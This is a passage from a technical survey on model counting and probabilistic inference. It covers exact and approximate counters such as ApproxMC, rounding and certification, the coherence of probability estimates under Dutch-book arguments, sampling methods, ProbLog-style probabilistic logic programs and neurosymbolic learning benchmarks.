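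ExactMC, a search-based counter, solved some formulas despite treewidth above 50 and a large independent support, though such formulas typically took it more than 200 seconds. The table method from the theory of counting could need about 2 × 10^15 entries for a single table at that treewidth. A search can avoid most of that work when many combinations of values contradict the clauses or lead to the same leftover formula.

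Shaw and Meel found that giving counters more time solved very few additional formulas, and on cryptographic formulas the counters finished within seconds or not at all. Knowing where a formula came from can help more. Marquis, Hashimoto and Fichte (2026), in *Model Counting*, summarise a talk by Stefan Szeider about compiling map-colouring problems on a grid. Most compilers can't distinguish the statements that describe the problem from the helper statements added when it is translated into CNF. Szeider and Alexis de Colnet arranged the circuit around the statements that describe the problem, which produced circuits at least 95% smaller than c2d's.

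These results may not carry over well to the beliefs of a general reasoner. Most of the formulas describe engineered objects, such as configurable software, and consist largely of strict rules. For the 2020 weighted track, Fichte and colleagues changed some of the weights in public formulas, so those weights were not necessarily anyone's estimates.

The Bayesian networks are the closest match to a set of uncertain beliefs, and nearly all the counters solved them within seconds. But only 29 networks were tested, with low treewidth, and *Variance Computation for Weighted Model Counting with Knowledge Compilation Approach* (2026) shows that networks of any fixed treewidth compile in polynomial time. People who build such networks usually limit the number of connections. Someone whose beliefs about the economy depend on beliefs about politics, the weather and technology, and vice versa, might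 have a formula with far higher treewidth. None of these studies tested formulas of that kind.

### Rounding errors

A program that searches exactly can still make rounding errors in its arithmetic. Ordinary floating-point numbers have about 16 significant digits and can't represent positive values below about 2^−1074. If a reasoner has seen the results of 2,000 fair coin tosses, the joint probability of those results is 2^−2000, which the computer rounds to 0. Every probability conditional on the tosses then becomes 0/0. A number format with a separate 64-bit exponent avoids this problem.

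Rounding causes little other error as long as no weight is negative. Each operation adds a relative error of about one part in 10^16, and multiplying or adding positive numbers doesn't magnify it. After a million operations in a row, the error is at most about one part in 10^10. The probabilities of a sentence and its negation might then add up to 1.0000000001, which would let a bettor win a hundredth of a cent for every million dollars staked.

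Some translations use negative weights, and then large numbers can cancel. In floating-point arithmetic, 1 + 10^−20 − 1 comes out as 0. Exact fractions solve this, but they take much more time and memory because the numerators and denominators can become very long. A method that needs less of both is to compute lower and upper limits for the answer in floating point and use fractions only if the limits are too far apart. *The Model Counting Competitions 2021–2023* (Fichte and Hecher, 2025) lists the counters SharpSAT-TD, GPMC and c2d as having unlimited precision, and D4 and Ganak as possibly losing a little.

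### Checking a count

Errors in the programs are a more serious risk, because a wrong count is hard to notice. For the timetable, 22 would look as plausible as 21. Shaw and Meel assumed that their counters were correct because the programs had consistently given correct counts in competitions. Marquis and colleagues are less confident, writing that bugs are "still quite prevalent in today's solvers". One known fault is cache poisoning, in which a clause learnt elsewhere in the search distorts the count for one part of the formula. The program then stores the wrong number and reuses it.

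A counter can guard against such faults by producing a certificate, which consists of its circuit and a proof that the circuit and the formula have the same worlds. The proof has two halves:

- Every world that the circuit accepts satisfies the formula. This half is easy. For each clause, the checker makes all the literals false and confirms that the circuit's count drops to zero.
- The circuit accepts every world that satisfies the formula. This half can be very hard to establish, so the certificate has to include an argument for it, usually by resolution. Resolution combines two clauses such as "A or C" and "B or not C" into "A or B". If it eventually produces an empty clause, the original clauses contradict each other.

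*count-catcher* (2026) turns certificates of this kind into theorems that the proof checker Lean verifies. The second half of the proof takes longer to produce than D4's count, and this step limits which counts the tool can certify. The tool doesn't yet handle weighted counts, so it can't certify most probabilities.

The size of a certificate also depends on its format. Beyersdorff and colleagues describe a family of formulas that a counter can solve in polynomial time if it branches in the right order, but whose certificates grow exponentially in an existing format called MICE. MICE had no rule for reusing the count of a formula that had already come up, and adding one reduced the certificates to polynomial size.

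### Formulas that defeat the search

Beyersdorff and colleagues also designed a proof format that matches the search. For any formula, the length of the shortest proof differs at most polynomially from the shortest running time the search can achieve by choosing the best statements to branch on. If a formula has no short proof in this format, no program that relies on this search can count its worlds quickly, whether or not P equals NP.

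Suppose 101 ferries each need their own berth in a harbour with 100 berths. A person can see at once that the count is zero. The CNF version has a clause for each ferry requiring it to have at least one berth, and further clauses that prevent any two ferries from sharing one. Resolution proofs that these clauses are contradictory grow exponentially with the number of berths, and so does the running time of the search. Actual counters also simplify formulas in ways that the analysis leaves out, so some might recognise this pattern.

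The search also depends on how a formula is written. "A and B and (A or C) and (A or not C) and (B or C) and (B or not C)" is true exactly when A and B are both true, so a circuit with one AND could represent it. But C connects the clauses about A to the clauses about B, so the program can't start by splitting them into separate problems. The cache has a similar weakness, since it reuses a stored result only when the leftover formula has the same clauses.

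Beyersdorff and colleagues therefore analyse a stronger version of the search, which treats two formulas as the same if they are true in the same worlds. If we ignore the work of proving those equivalences, this version could build any circuit made of branches and splits. They conjecture, but have not proved, that it is strictly more powerful than the current method. They also leave open how a program could find the equivalent formulas efficiently.

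## Approximate counting and sampling with error guarantees

When a formula is too hard for every exact counter, a reasoner can still try to estimate its probability. The difficulty depends on the kind of error the reasoner will accept. An absolute error of 0.01 is easy to achieve if the basic statements are independent or come from a Bayesian network, because a program can draw random worlds and report the fraction in which the formula is true. About 18,400 worlds give an estimate within 0.01 of the true probability with 95% confidence, however many basic statements the formula has.

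Estimates of rare events need a small relative error, not just a small absolute one. If a dam fails with probability one in 100,000, estimates of 0 and one in 200 are both within 0.01 of the truth. Someone planning for floods needs an estimate within, say, 10% of the true probability, or at least within a factor of two.

### Even a rough relative error is hard

A program with a guaranteed relative error must return 0 when a formula has no satisfying worlds and a positive number when it has any, so it solves the satisfiability problem. *On randomized counting versus randomised decision* (2018) gives the argument for programs that make random choices and sometimes fail. The method runs the estimator with a relative error of 1/4 and a failure probability of 1/4, and answers "satisfiable" if the result is at least 1/2. The result is 0 if there are no satisfying worlds, and if there are any, it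 is at least 3/4 in at least three runs out of four.

No polynomial-time program can guarantee a relative error for every CNF formula unless NP = RP, which would mean randomised algorithms could solve every NP problem in polynomial time. Clinch, Mackenzie and colleagues (2026) note in *Faster Exponential-Time Approximate Counting via Bounded Self-Reductions* that the same applies to formulas whose clauses have two literals, even though finding a single satisfying world is then easy.

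Asking only for the right order of magnitude doesn't make counting easier, because a rough estimate for a longer formula gives a close estimate for the original. If a formula has N satisfying worlds, then joining 50 copies of it with AND, with new names for the basic statements in each copy, gives a formula with N^50. If an estimate of N^50 is within a factor of 100, its 50th root is within a factor of 100^(1/50), or about 1.10, of N.

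Conditional probabilities are hard to estimate even when an absolute error is allowed. Suppose a formula F has N satisfying worlds, and X is a new basic statement that doesn't appear in F. Let the evidence be "either X and F are true, or X is false and every other basic statement is true". The evidence is true in N worlds where X is true and in one where X is false. If all worlds are equally likely, the probability of X given the evidence is N/(N + 1), which is 0 if F is unsatisfiable and at least 1/2 otherwise. An estimate within 0.2 of this probability is therefore enough to decide whether F is satisfiable.

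In the worst case, approximate counting may be only slightly faster than exact counting. For formulas with two-literal clauses and n basic statements, Clinch and colleagues estimate the number of solutions in 1.2373^n steps, while the best exact method they cite takes 1.2377^n. That is about 3% fewer steps when n is 100. Their method starts from an upper limit b on the count and lists up to √b solutions. If there are fewer than √b, the list gives the exact count. Otherwise, at least √b of the b candidates are solutions, so random draws find one within about √b tries on average. The improvement is larger for independent sets (groups of points in a network with no two linked), where the bound on the number of steps fell from 1.2041^n to 1.1869^n.

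### What a satisfiability solver adds

A program that can call a satisfiability solver can estimate a count in polynomial time, apart from the time the solver takes. In *Approximate Model Counting*, Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) describe Larry Stockmeyer's 1983 result that about log n yes-or-no calls are both sufficient and necessary for n basic statements and a fixed tolerance. They are necessary because the count can be anything up to 2^n, so even finding the nearest power of two means choosing among about n answers, and each call at best halves the number of answers left.

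Real solvers also return a satisfying world, which contains up to n bits of information instead of the one bit in a yes-or-no answer. Chakraborty and colleagues proved that this extra information hardly reduces the number of solver calls. According to *Sampling Techniques for Boolean Satisfiability* (2014), Stockmeyer also had a deterministic method, but it needed a solver for questions harder than satisfiability. Mark Jerrum, Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani then showed that random choices and an ordinary satisfiability solver are enough.

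Nobody knows how to use the solver to count exactly in polynomial time. If P equalled NP, the solver itself could run in polynomial time, and so could approximate counting, even if exact counting could not.

### Counting by random halving

The method relies on random parity constraints. A program puts each basic statement into a subset with probability 1/2, then tosses a coin to decide whether the number of true statements in the subset must be odd or even. Each world passes this constraint with probability 1/2. Two different worlds pass independently, because they disagree on some statement and that statement is in the subset only half the time. Each constraint therefore removes about half the satisfying worlds on average, however they are arranged. Fixing the truth value of a random statement wouldn't do this, because if A is true in all the satisfying worlds, requiring A to be false removes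 them all.

ApproxMC, the leading program of this kind, works as follows:

1. Ask the solver for satisfying worlds one at a time, up to a threshold. If they run out first, the count is exact.
2. Otherwise, add random parity constraints until fewer worlds than the threshold remain.
3. If m constraints were enough, multiply the number of remaining worlds by 2^m.
4. Repeat with new constraints and take the median of the results.

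For a formula with N satisfying worlds, a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ, the estimate c satisfies

P( N/(1 + ε) ≤ c ≤ (1 + ε)·N ) ≥ 1 − δ

The probability in the guarantee comes from the program's own coin tosses, so the guarantee holds for every formula. The same method works for weighted counts after the weights are translated into fair coins.

*Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example that can be read as reserving five berths for two ferries. Each berth is free or reserved for one ferry, which gives 3^5 = 243 arrangements. Each ferry needs at least one berth, and 63 arrangements leave some ferry without one, so the true count is 180. With ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, the threshold is 73. Two parity constraints leave an average of 45 of the 180 arrangements, with a standard deviation of about 6. A round that ends with 46 arrangements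 gives an estimate of 4 × 46 = 184, which is the answer in the paper's example.

A single round is wrong with probability at most 0.36. The program runs nine rounds and takes the median, which is wrong only if at least five rounds are wrong. The probability of that is at most about 0.19.

The number of solver calls grows like (1/ε²) · log n · log(1/δ), so a tighter tolerance requires many more calls. The threshold rises from 73 at ε = 0.8 to about 1,300 at ε = 0.1 and 101,000 at ε = 0.01. A pattern in the formula can also make one draw go wrong. If A and B have the same truth value in every satisfying world, a parity constraint on just those two keeps all the worlds or none. *Algebraic Diversity of Switching Functions* (2026) shows that the variance of one draw depends on how strongly the solutions favour one value of the parities in use.

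### Recent versions of ApproxMC

Supratik Chakraborty, Kuldeep Meel and Moshe Vardi introduced the program in *A Scalable Approximate Model Counter* (2013). Later versions mostly reduce the number of rounds or the work in each round.

*Rounding Meets Approximate Model Counting* (Yang and Meel, 2023) used the fact that the median is wrong only if at least half the repetitions are wrong in the same direction. Its version of the algorithm rounds very small results up, which makes it easier to bound the error in each direction. At ε = 0.8, the number of repetitions fell from 21 to 5 for a failure probability of 0.1, and from 117 to 19 for 0.001. The program ran about four times as fast and solved 204 more of 1,890 formulas. *Systematic Parameter Decision in Approximate Model Counting* (Lei, Takisaka and colleagues, 2025) made the program another 1.65 to 2.46 times faster by computing the best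 threshold and rounding value instead of choosing them by hand.

*Towards Real-Time Approximate Counting* (Pote, Meel and Yang, 2025) describes ApproxMC7, which sets the threshold to one. It looks for the largest number of constraints that still leaves a solution, so each test takes a single solver call. On one formula with about 13,000 basic statements, the number of calls fell from 336 to 17 at ε = 13. But the method works only for ε above 1, and at ε = 13 it is accurate enough to find an order of magnitude but not to price a bet, since a true probability of 0.05 could come out as 0.7.

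Tan and colleagues used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to prove the basic algorithm's guarantee and built a checker for individual runs. In the process, they found a bug in the underlying solver and a slight bias in the program's random bits. Their tool fully certified 84.7% of the runs that produced a certificate, assuming the random bits are truly random. However, Marquis and colleagues report that exact methods are often faster as well as more precise.

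### Formulas that are an OR of ANDs

Relative error is easy to guarantee without a solver for formulas in disjunctive normal form (DNF). A DNF formula is an OR of clauses, each of which is an AND of literals. A list of ways for something to fail, such as "pumps A and B both break, or pumps B and C both break", has this form. Exact counting is still #P-complete, and plain sampling may need exponentially many worlds if every clause is improbable.

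Richard Karp and Michael Luby found a way round this in the 1980s. Burkhardt, Harris and Schmitt (2026), in *Scalable Algorithms for Approximate DNF Model Counting*, describe the basic procedure:

1. Pick a clause at random, with probability proportional to its own probability.
2. Make all its literals true and draw the other basic statements as usual.
3. Count how many clauses are true in the resulting world, and call this number L. It is at least 1.
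4. Average 1/L over many repetitions and multiply by the sum of the clauses' probabilities.

The sum counts a world once for every clause that is true in it, and the factor 1/L corrects for that. Suppose each pump breaks with probability 1/2. Each clause then has probability 1/4, so the sum is 1/2. Whichever clause the program picks, the other is also true half the time, so 1/L averages 3/4. The estimate therefore approaches 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8, the correct probability. With m clauses, 1/L is never below 1/m, so the number of repetitions needed for a given relative error grows at most in proportion to m. *Notes on Randomized Algorithms* (2020) points out that the method works for any union of sets if one can compute the size of each set, sample from it and test membership.

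Burkhardt and colleagues stop checking clauses once the result no longer matters, and reuse one clause order across repetitions. With a 5% error, a 5% failure probability and 100,000 variables and clauses, their program took 12 seconds, compared with five and a half hours for an older algorithm by Karp, Luby and Neal Madras. It handled 100 million variables in about six and a half hours. A polynomial-time guarantee doesn't always make a program practical. The first algorithm with such a guarantee for counting the words of length n that an automaton with m states accepts had a running time proportional to n^17 · m^17, according to Meel and de Colnet's *Towards Practical FPRAS for #NFA* (2025).

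The DNF guarantee also doesn't extend to the formula's negation. If the probability of at least one failure is 0.999999, an estimate within 5% is almost useless for estimating the one-in-a-million chance that nothing fails. The negation of a DNF is a CNF, and guaranteeing a relative error bound for a CNF is NP-hard.

### Separate estimates can contradict each other

Suppose A has probability 0.5, and a reasoner estimates the probabilities of A and "not A" in separate runs, each with a guaranteed relative error of at most 10%. Both runs can return 0.55 within that guarantee. A bettor can then sell the reasoner a ticket on each sentence at a price of 0.55. Exactly one ticket pays 1, so the reasoner loses 0.10 whether or not A is true. With ε = 0.8, the setting Shaw and Meel used in their comparison of counters, both estimates could be 0.90.

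A reasoner can estimate the probability of A and subtract it from 1 to get the probability of "not A", but estimates for other sentences can still conflict. Suppose A has probability 0.30 and "A and B" has probability 0.29. Estimates within 10% of these values could be 0.28 for A and 0.31 for "A and B". The conjunction would then be more probable than A, and the probability of B given A would be 0.31/0.28, or about 1.11. Repairing all such conflicts requires finding a coherent set of probabilities close to the estimates, which is at least as hard as checking coherence.

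Using the same random constraints for every question helps, but taking medians can bring the incoherence back. Suppose exactly one of A, B and C is true, and three rounds give these estimates:

| Round | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Median | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The medians are incoherent even though each round is coherent. The averages would be coherent, at 1/3 each, but a single very bad round affects an average more than a median.

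### One pool of worlds for every question

The reasoner can avoid these conflicts by drawing a pool of worlds once and answering every question from it. The probability of a sentence is then the fraction of the pool in which it is true. A pool of k worlds, each with weight 1/k, is a probability distribution over worlds, so the answers computed from it are coherent even if the pool is small or badly drawn.

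In the earlier ferry example, a storm has probability 0.3 and a cancellation 0.34. A pool of 1,000 worlds might contain 290 storms, 262 of them with a cancellation, and 74 cancellations on calm days. The reasoner would give a storm probability 0.29, a cancellation 0.336, and a storm given a cancellation 262/336, or about 0.78. Each number is slightly wrong, but no Dutch book exists against them. If the reasoner instead drew a new pool of 1,000 for each question, its estimates for a sentence with probability 0.5 and for that sentence's negation would typically add up to about 0.02 more or less than 1.

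Rare events require the largest pools. A sentence with probability p is true in about one of every 1/p sampled worlds. The dam fails with probability one in 100,000, so a pool of 1,000 worlds has a 99% chance of containing no failure. It takes about 300,000 worlds for a 95% chance of at least one failure, and about 10 million to estimate the probability with a typical relative error of 10%. Until a failure appears in the pool, the reasoner gives it probability 0. This is coherent, but a reasoner who considers 0 a fair price would give away tickets on the dam's failure.

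Conditioning makes the problem worse, because the reasoner can use only the worlds that match the evidence. If the evidence has probability one in 10,000, a pool of a million worlds leaves about 100, and an estimate near 1/2 has a typical error of 0.05. If a sentence has probability 0.001 given that evidence, the reasoner needs 10 million worlds to get, on average, one that matches the evidence and makes the sentence true. A record of 30 fair coin tosses matches only about one world in a billion, so a pool of a million will probably contain no match, which leaves the estimate undefined at 0/0.

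A solver can instead draw worlds that already satisfy the evidence. For problems like this, approximate counting and nearly uniform sampling are equally hard. A program with good counts can draw a sample by settling the basic statements one at a time, making each true with a probability equal to the share of remaining worlds in which it is true. It can also estimate those shares from good samples and multiply them to get a count. According to Chakraborty and colleagues, the original method of Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani takes on the order of n² log n solver calls per sample for n basic statements, while the newer UniSamp takes about log n. For 1,000 statements, that is about 10 million calls compared with 10, ignoring constants.

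### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws worlds from a convenient distribution and weights them to correct for its difference from the target distribution. To find the probability of a storm given a cancellation, a program can fix the cancellation, draw storms with probability 0.3, and weight each world by the chance of a cancellation in that weather. Out of ten worlds, about three are stormy, with a weight of 0.9 each, and seven are calm, with a weight of 0.1 each. The stormy worlds have 2.7 of the total weight of 3.4, which gives the correct answer of 0.79 without discarding any worlds.

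A weighted pool is as coherent as an unweighted one if the reasoner divides by the pool's total weight. Without that division, the probabilities of A and "not A" may not sum to 1.

The method fails when a few worlds have nearly all the weight. Suppose 100 independent statements each have probability 0.9, but the program draws them with fair coins. The weights then vary so much that matching the accuracy of one direct sample would take about 3 × 10^21 draws. Most pools will contain no world with a typical number of true statements, and the pool may show no sign of this. *Approximating Pareto Frontiers in Stochastic Multi-Objective Optimization via Hashing and Randomization* (2026) notes that counters based on importance sampling or Markov chains give either no guarantee or a one-sided one. A nonnegative estimate that is right on average exceeds ten times the true count at most a tenth of the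 time, but it can be far too low almost every time.

### Markov chains and slow mixing

A Markov chain sampler moves from world to world in small random steps. In the simplest version, Glauber dynamics, the program picks one basic statement at random and redraws its truth value according to its probability given all the others. This requires only the relative weights of two worlds, so the program never computes the total weight, which can be the hardest part of a weighted count. After enough steps, the current world is close to a random draw from the right distribution. The number of steps this takes is called the mixing time.

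If the mixing time is too long, the error guarantee is lost. Suppose a strong rule makes 50 sailings nearly always run together or not at all, with equal probability. A chain that starts with all of them running must cancel them one by one, through worlds with very low weight, to reach the other group, and in practice it may never get there. The pool would still be coherent, but the reasoner would give each sailing a probability near 1 instead of 1/2. With the strict rule "exactly one of A and B is true", a chain that changes one statement at a time can't move between the permitted worlds. Starting several chains from different worlds may expose such a problem, but their agreement doesn't prove that they have found every group.

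The boundary between fast and slow mixing is known precisely for one family of distributions. Take a network in which each point has at most d links, and give an independent set of k points the weight λ^k. Ju, Liu and Yin (2026), in *Fine-Grained Complexity Across the Computational Phase Transition*, study the threshold

λ_c = (d − 1)^(d−1) / (d − 2)^d

Glauber dynamics mixes in polynomial time for λ up to this threshold. For any fixed λ above it, no polynomial-time method can approximate the count or sample for every such network unless NP = RP. The threshold is about 1.05 for five links per point and 0.76 for six. Plain counting has λ = 1, so it is easy to approximate with up to five links per point but hard with six. In logical terms, each link is a clause of the form "not A or not B", so allowing each statement to appear in six clauses instead of five is enough to make approximate counting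 hard.

Ju and colleagues also found that if λ exceeds the threshold by a small fraction δ in a network of n points, the worst mixing time is about e^(c·n·δ²/d) times a power of n, for some constant c. It stays polynomial only while δ is at most on the order of √(d · log n / n). For a range of δ just above zero, any method that reduced this exponent by a fixed power would speed up satisfiability by a similar amount. The satisfiability algorithms that OpenAI and Anthropic released in October 2026 don't improve on Glauber dynamics in this range. When δ is about n^(−1/3), they take up to 2^O(n/√log n) steps, while Glauber dynamics takes about e^O(n^(1/3)).

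### Asking a thousand related questions

Most of these guarantees apply to one question at a time, but Pote and colleagues note that some applications make thousands of counting queries. If each answer has a failure probability δ of 0.1, up to 100 of a thousand answers can be outside the tolerance on average. To have a 90% chance that all thousand are within it, the reasoner can set δ to 0.0001 for each answer. The number of rounds grows only with log(1/δ), so by Yang and Meel's figures this would take roughly 26 rounds per question instead of 5.

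Even if all thousand answers are within 10% of the true probabilities, they can include 500 pairs in which a sentence and its negation each get 0.55. More rounds make it less likely that an answer falls outside the error bound, but they don't make the answers consistent with each other. A smaller ε limits the inconsistency. At ε = 0.01, the probabilities of a sentence and its negation sum to at most 1.01, but because the number of solver calls grows with 1/ε², this takes about 100 times as many calls as ε = 0.1.

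A shared pool of worlds takes much less computation when probabilities are moderate. About 18,400 worlds give an absolute error of 0.01 with 95% confidence for a single question. About 53,000 give the same guarantee for a thousand questions at once, and the answers are coherent.

This accuracy guarantee assumes that the questions don't depend on the pool. A bettor who has seen the pool can ask about the sentence "the actual world is one of these 53,000". The reasoner gives it probability 1, but if the worlds describe 100 fair coin tosses, its true probability is about 4 × 10^−26. The reasoner would pay 1 for a ticket that is almost certainly worthless. This bet isn't a Dutch book, because the ticket pays out in 53,000 of the 2^100 worlds. Drawing a new pool for each question would prevent this, but the answers would no longer be coherent with each other.

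## Probabilistic logic programs

Like a pool of sampled worlds, a probabilistic logic program gives coherent answers because they all come from one distribution, but it doesn't need sampling. The modeller writes random facts and logical rules, which together determine a single distribution over worlds. Most probabilistic logic programming languages, including ProbLog (2007), use the definition Sato (1995) gave in *A Statistical Learning Method for Logic Programs with Distribution Semantics*.

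### Random facts and rules

In ProbLog, each random fact has a probability and is independent of the others. Suppose ferries sail between three ports. The link from a to b runs with probability 0.8, the link from b to c with probability 0.9, and the direct link from a to c with probability 0.1. Two rules define a connection:

- X is connected to Y if a link from X to Y runs.
- X is connected to Y if a link from X to some port Z runs and Z is connected to Y.

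The program produces a world by tossing a biased coin for each fact, then applying the rules until nothing new follows. Everything derived is true in that world and everything else is false. The three links give eight worlds, and a is connected to c in five of them, whose probabilities sum to 0.748. The answer to any other question about the ports is also a sum over these eight worlds, so no Dutch book against the answers exists.

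The closed-world assumption makes every statement that can't be derived from the program false. If the rules were ordinary logical implications, a could be connected to c even in a world where no link runs, and the probability of a connection could be anything from 0.748 to 1. Under the closed-world assumption, it is exactly 0.748.

Sato's definition also covers programs with infinitely many facts. For these programs, it satisfies Gaifman's condition on general rules, for objects that have names. But these programs can describe any Turing machine, so no algorithm can compute all their probabilities. The systems below work with finitely many facts.

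### Overlapping proofs

There are two ways to prove that a is connected to c. The direct link has probability 0.1, and the route through b has probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Adding these gives 0.82, but that double-counts the worlds where all three links are present. Those worlds have probability 0.072, so the probability that a is connected to c is 0.82 − 0.072 = 0.748.

This overlap makes exact answers hard to compute. Each further proof roughly doubles the number of corrections, as with clauses added to a compiled circuit. If ten ports are all linked to each other, 109,601 routes lead from one port to another without visiting any port twice.

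Some languages avoid the problem by restricting the rules. PRISM, which Sato also helped develop, requires rules with the same conclusion to be mutually exclusive, so their probabilities can be added. This suits processes that make one choice at a time, and Sato and Kameya's *Parameter Learning of Logic Programs for Symbolic-Statistical Modeling* gives a learning algorithm for such programs. The ferry program could meet the requirement if the second route became "the direct link doesn't run, but the other two do". That route would have probability 0.9 × 0.72 = 0.648, and the total would be 0.1 + 0.648 = 0.748. ProbLog accepts overlapping rules and uses a compiler to find exclusive cases.

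### From a program to a circuit

Fierens, Van den Broeck and colleagues (2013), in *Inference and Learning in Probabilistic Logic Programs using Weighted Boolean Formulas*, describe how the second version of ProbLog answers a question:

1. Work backwards from the question and the evidence to find the rules that matter, and ground them by replacing variables with actual objects. Drop any rule that the evidence makes inapplicable.
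2. Rewrite rules that depend on each other in a cycle.
3. Convert the result to a weighted formula. Random facts keep their probabilities as weights, and derived statements have weight 1.
4. Compile the formula into a d-DNNF, the kind of circuit that exact model counters produce.
5. Evaluate the circuit. One pass up gives the probability of the evidence, and a second pass down gives the probability of every statement together with the evidence.

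Without cycles, the conversion in step 3 simply replaces each "if" with "if and only if", so an alarm sounds exactly when there is a burglary or an earthquake. With cycles, this gives wrong answers. In an example from Fierens and colleagues, two people each start smoking from stress with probability 0.2, and each influences the other with probability 0.3. A person smokes if stressed or if influenced by a smoker. The "if and only if" version allows a world where neither is stressed but both smoke, each because of the other. The program's rules can't derive that world, since neither person has a reason to start. It has weight 0.8² × 0.3² = 0.0576, so the weights would sum to 1.0576. The conversion therefore has to break the cycle, which can add many clauses.

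Compilation is usually the first stage to become infeasible. In tests on a social network and a set of university web pages, grounding took about a second at most. One method of converting the rules never took more than half a second, while another produced smaller formulas for small problems but took too long on large ones. Compilation to d-DNNF could handle only 18 web pages, and compilation to an older circuit format only three or four. Cycles make compilation harder by enlarging the formula. Dropping inapplicable rules shrank the ground programs by only 17% on average, but it removed up to 90% of the clauses because it broke some cycles.

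Fierens and colleagues also asked for the probability of a path between two points on a square grid, where each link exists with probability 0.5. ProbLog took 110 seconds on average when the points were ten diagonal steps apart, with 320 links and about 8.1 million routes. At 12 steps, every run exceeded the 300-second limit. Those times are from 2013, but the growth in running time is still a problem. Valentin, Genevès and colleagues (2026) report in *DPNL* that ProbLog ran out of time on a network of only seven points. Any point in that network could link to any other, whereas the grid has no cycles because its links all lead towards the far corner.

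### How hard each kind of program is

Cozman and Mauá (2017), in *On the Semantics and Complexity of Probabilistic Logic Programs*, classify programs by how hard it is to decide whether a probability exceeds a given threshold. PP, the counterpart of #P, contains yes-or-no questions of this kind. PP^NP also allows calls to a satisfiability solver while examining each world, and PEXP allows exponentially long computations in each world.

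| Cycles in the program | No variables | Limited number of objects per relation | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or none through "not" | PP | PP^NP | PEXP |
| Any, with interval answers | PP^NP | PP^(NP^NP) | Open |
| Any, with an "undefined" truth value | PP | PP^NP | PEXP |

Each problem is complete for the class listed in its entry. A relation such as "a link runs from X to Y" connects two objects. Limiting the number of objects a relation can connect keeps the list of possible ground facts short, but this isn't enough to show that the problem is in PP, because a single rule can still have many variables. Suppose an alliance exists if any 20 ports all have links to each other. Even when every link is known, finding such a group is NP-complete if the size of the group can vary.

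Cycles without "not" don't raise the complexity class, although they make the formulas larger in practice. Inference is easy for programs without variables if their treewidth is low. Small changes can make other easy cases hard. For example, if a program has no cycles and no "not", and each statement is the conclusion of at most one rule, computing the probability that given statements are all true takes polynomial time, but allowing "not" makes the same task PP-complete.

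### Programs that leave a question open

When rules form a cycle through "not", the same facts can allow more than one world. In one of Cozman and Mauá's examples, Dilbert is a man with probability 0.9. A man is single if he isn't a husband, and a husband if he isn't single. If Dilbert is a man, the program has two stable models, one in which he is single and one in which he is a husband. A stable model is roughly a world in which the rules justify everything that is true, given what is false.

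Under the credal semantics, the program represents all the distributions that divide the 0.9 between the two stable models, so the probability that Dilbert is a husband is an interval from 0 to 0.9. Finding such an interval requires going through every choice of facts. The lower limit is the total probability of the choices where the statement is true in all stable models, and the upper limit is the total for those where it is true in at least one. This is harder than ordinary inference because each choice of facts may have many stable models.

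The intervals are valid bounds, but a reasoner can't pick a number from each one independently. "Husband" and "single" both have an upper limit of 0.9, yet they exclude each other, so giving both 0.9 would be incoherent. To get a single probability for each, the reasoner has to choose one distribution from the set.

The well-founded semantics instead gives statements a third truth value, "undefined". The statement that Dilbert is a husband is then true with probability 0, false with probability 0.1, and undefined with probability 0.9. This is easier to compute, but a reasoner who used the first two numbers as prices would sell tickets on "true" and "false" for a total of 0.1 and always owe 1. Cozman and Mauá find the credal semantics easier to interpret.

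Some programs have no stable model for certain facts, such as one where a barber shaves himself exactly if he doesn't. Checking that a stable model exists for every choice of facts is a problem one level above NP in the polynomial hierarchy. ProbLog accepts only programs in which each choice of facts gives exactly one world. Any program without cycles through "not" meets this condition, so its coherence needs no further check.

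### Neural networks as a source of facts

DeepProbLog and Scallop let a neural network supply the probabilities. In a standard test, the network sees images of two handwritten numbers and the system has to give their sum. For each image of a digit, the network gives probabilities for the values 0 to 9, and the program does the addition. During training, the system learns the correct sum but never the individual digits. If two single digits sum to 3, with p for the first image and q for the second, the probability of that answer is

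P(sum is 3) = p(0)·q(3) + p(1)·q(2) + p(2)·q(1) + p(3)·q(0)

Training adjusts the network to make the correct answer more probable. This requires the gradient, which describes how the answer's probability changes with each input. A compiled circuit contains only additions and multiplications, so the gradient is easy to compute. In the ferry example, with x, y and z as the probabilities of the links a–b, b–c and a–c, the circuit is

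P = z + (1 − z)·x·y

A pass up the circuit computes P = 0.748, and a pass down computes its derivatives, which are (1 − z)·y = 0.81 for x, (1 − z)·x = 0.72 for y, and 1 − x·y = 0.28 for z. If a network had estimated these probabilities and a passenger did get from a to c, training would raise all three, and x the most. Ordinary backpropagation then carries the gradient into the network.

Without a small circuit, gradients are as hard to compute as probabilities. For any formula F and a new independent fact X, the probability of "F and X" is P(F)·P(X), so its derivative with respect to P(X) is P(F). A method that computes every gradient can therefore compute every probability, which is #P-hard. *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning* (2024) studies the complexity of this kind of learning. *DeepProofLog* (2025) points out that most attempts to scale up these systems assume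 the proofs themselves are easy to find. It treats proof search as a series of decisions that an agent can learn to make.

Valentin and colleagues compared several systems on the addition test. The table gives the share of sums each system got right after training:

| System | Two-digit numbers | Three-digit | Four-digit | Eight-digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog (exact) | 0.91 | Timed out | Timed out | Timed out |
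| DPNL (exact) | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.83 | Timed out |
| DPNL (stopped early) | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Scallop (best k proofs) | 0.83 | 0.75 | Timed out | Timed out |
| A-NeSI (learned inference, best version) | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.70 |

Scallop's exact mode timed out even on two-digit addition. DPNL, built by Valentin and colleagues, fixes one variable at a time and stops exploring a branch as soon as the answer is settled, instead of listing all the proofs first. Its exact reasoning still took 0.03 seconds per training example with two-digit numbers, 0.48 with three and 6.1 with four, although four-digit addition involves only eight images with ten possible values each.

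The accuracy figures depend on more than inference. The A-NeSI paper reports an accuracy of 0.93 on four-digit numbers after much longer training. In a test of identifying plants from their leaves, with at most 120 combinations of features, DPNL reached 0.81, Scallop's exact mode 0.77 and DeepProbLog 0.43. All three compute exact probabilities, so the gaps must come from other differences in how the systems were trained.

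### What the approximations give up

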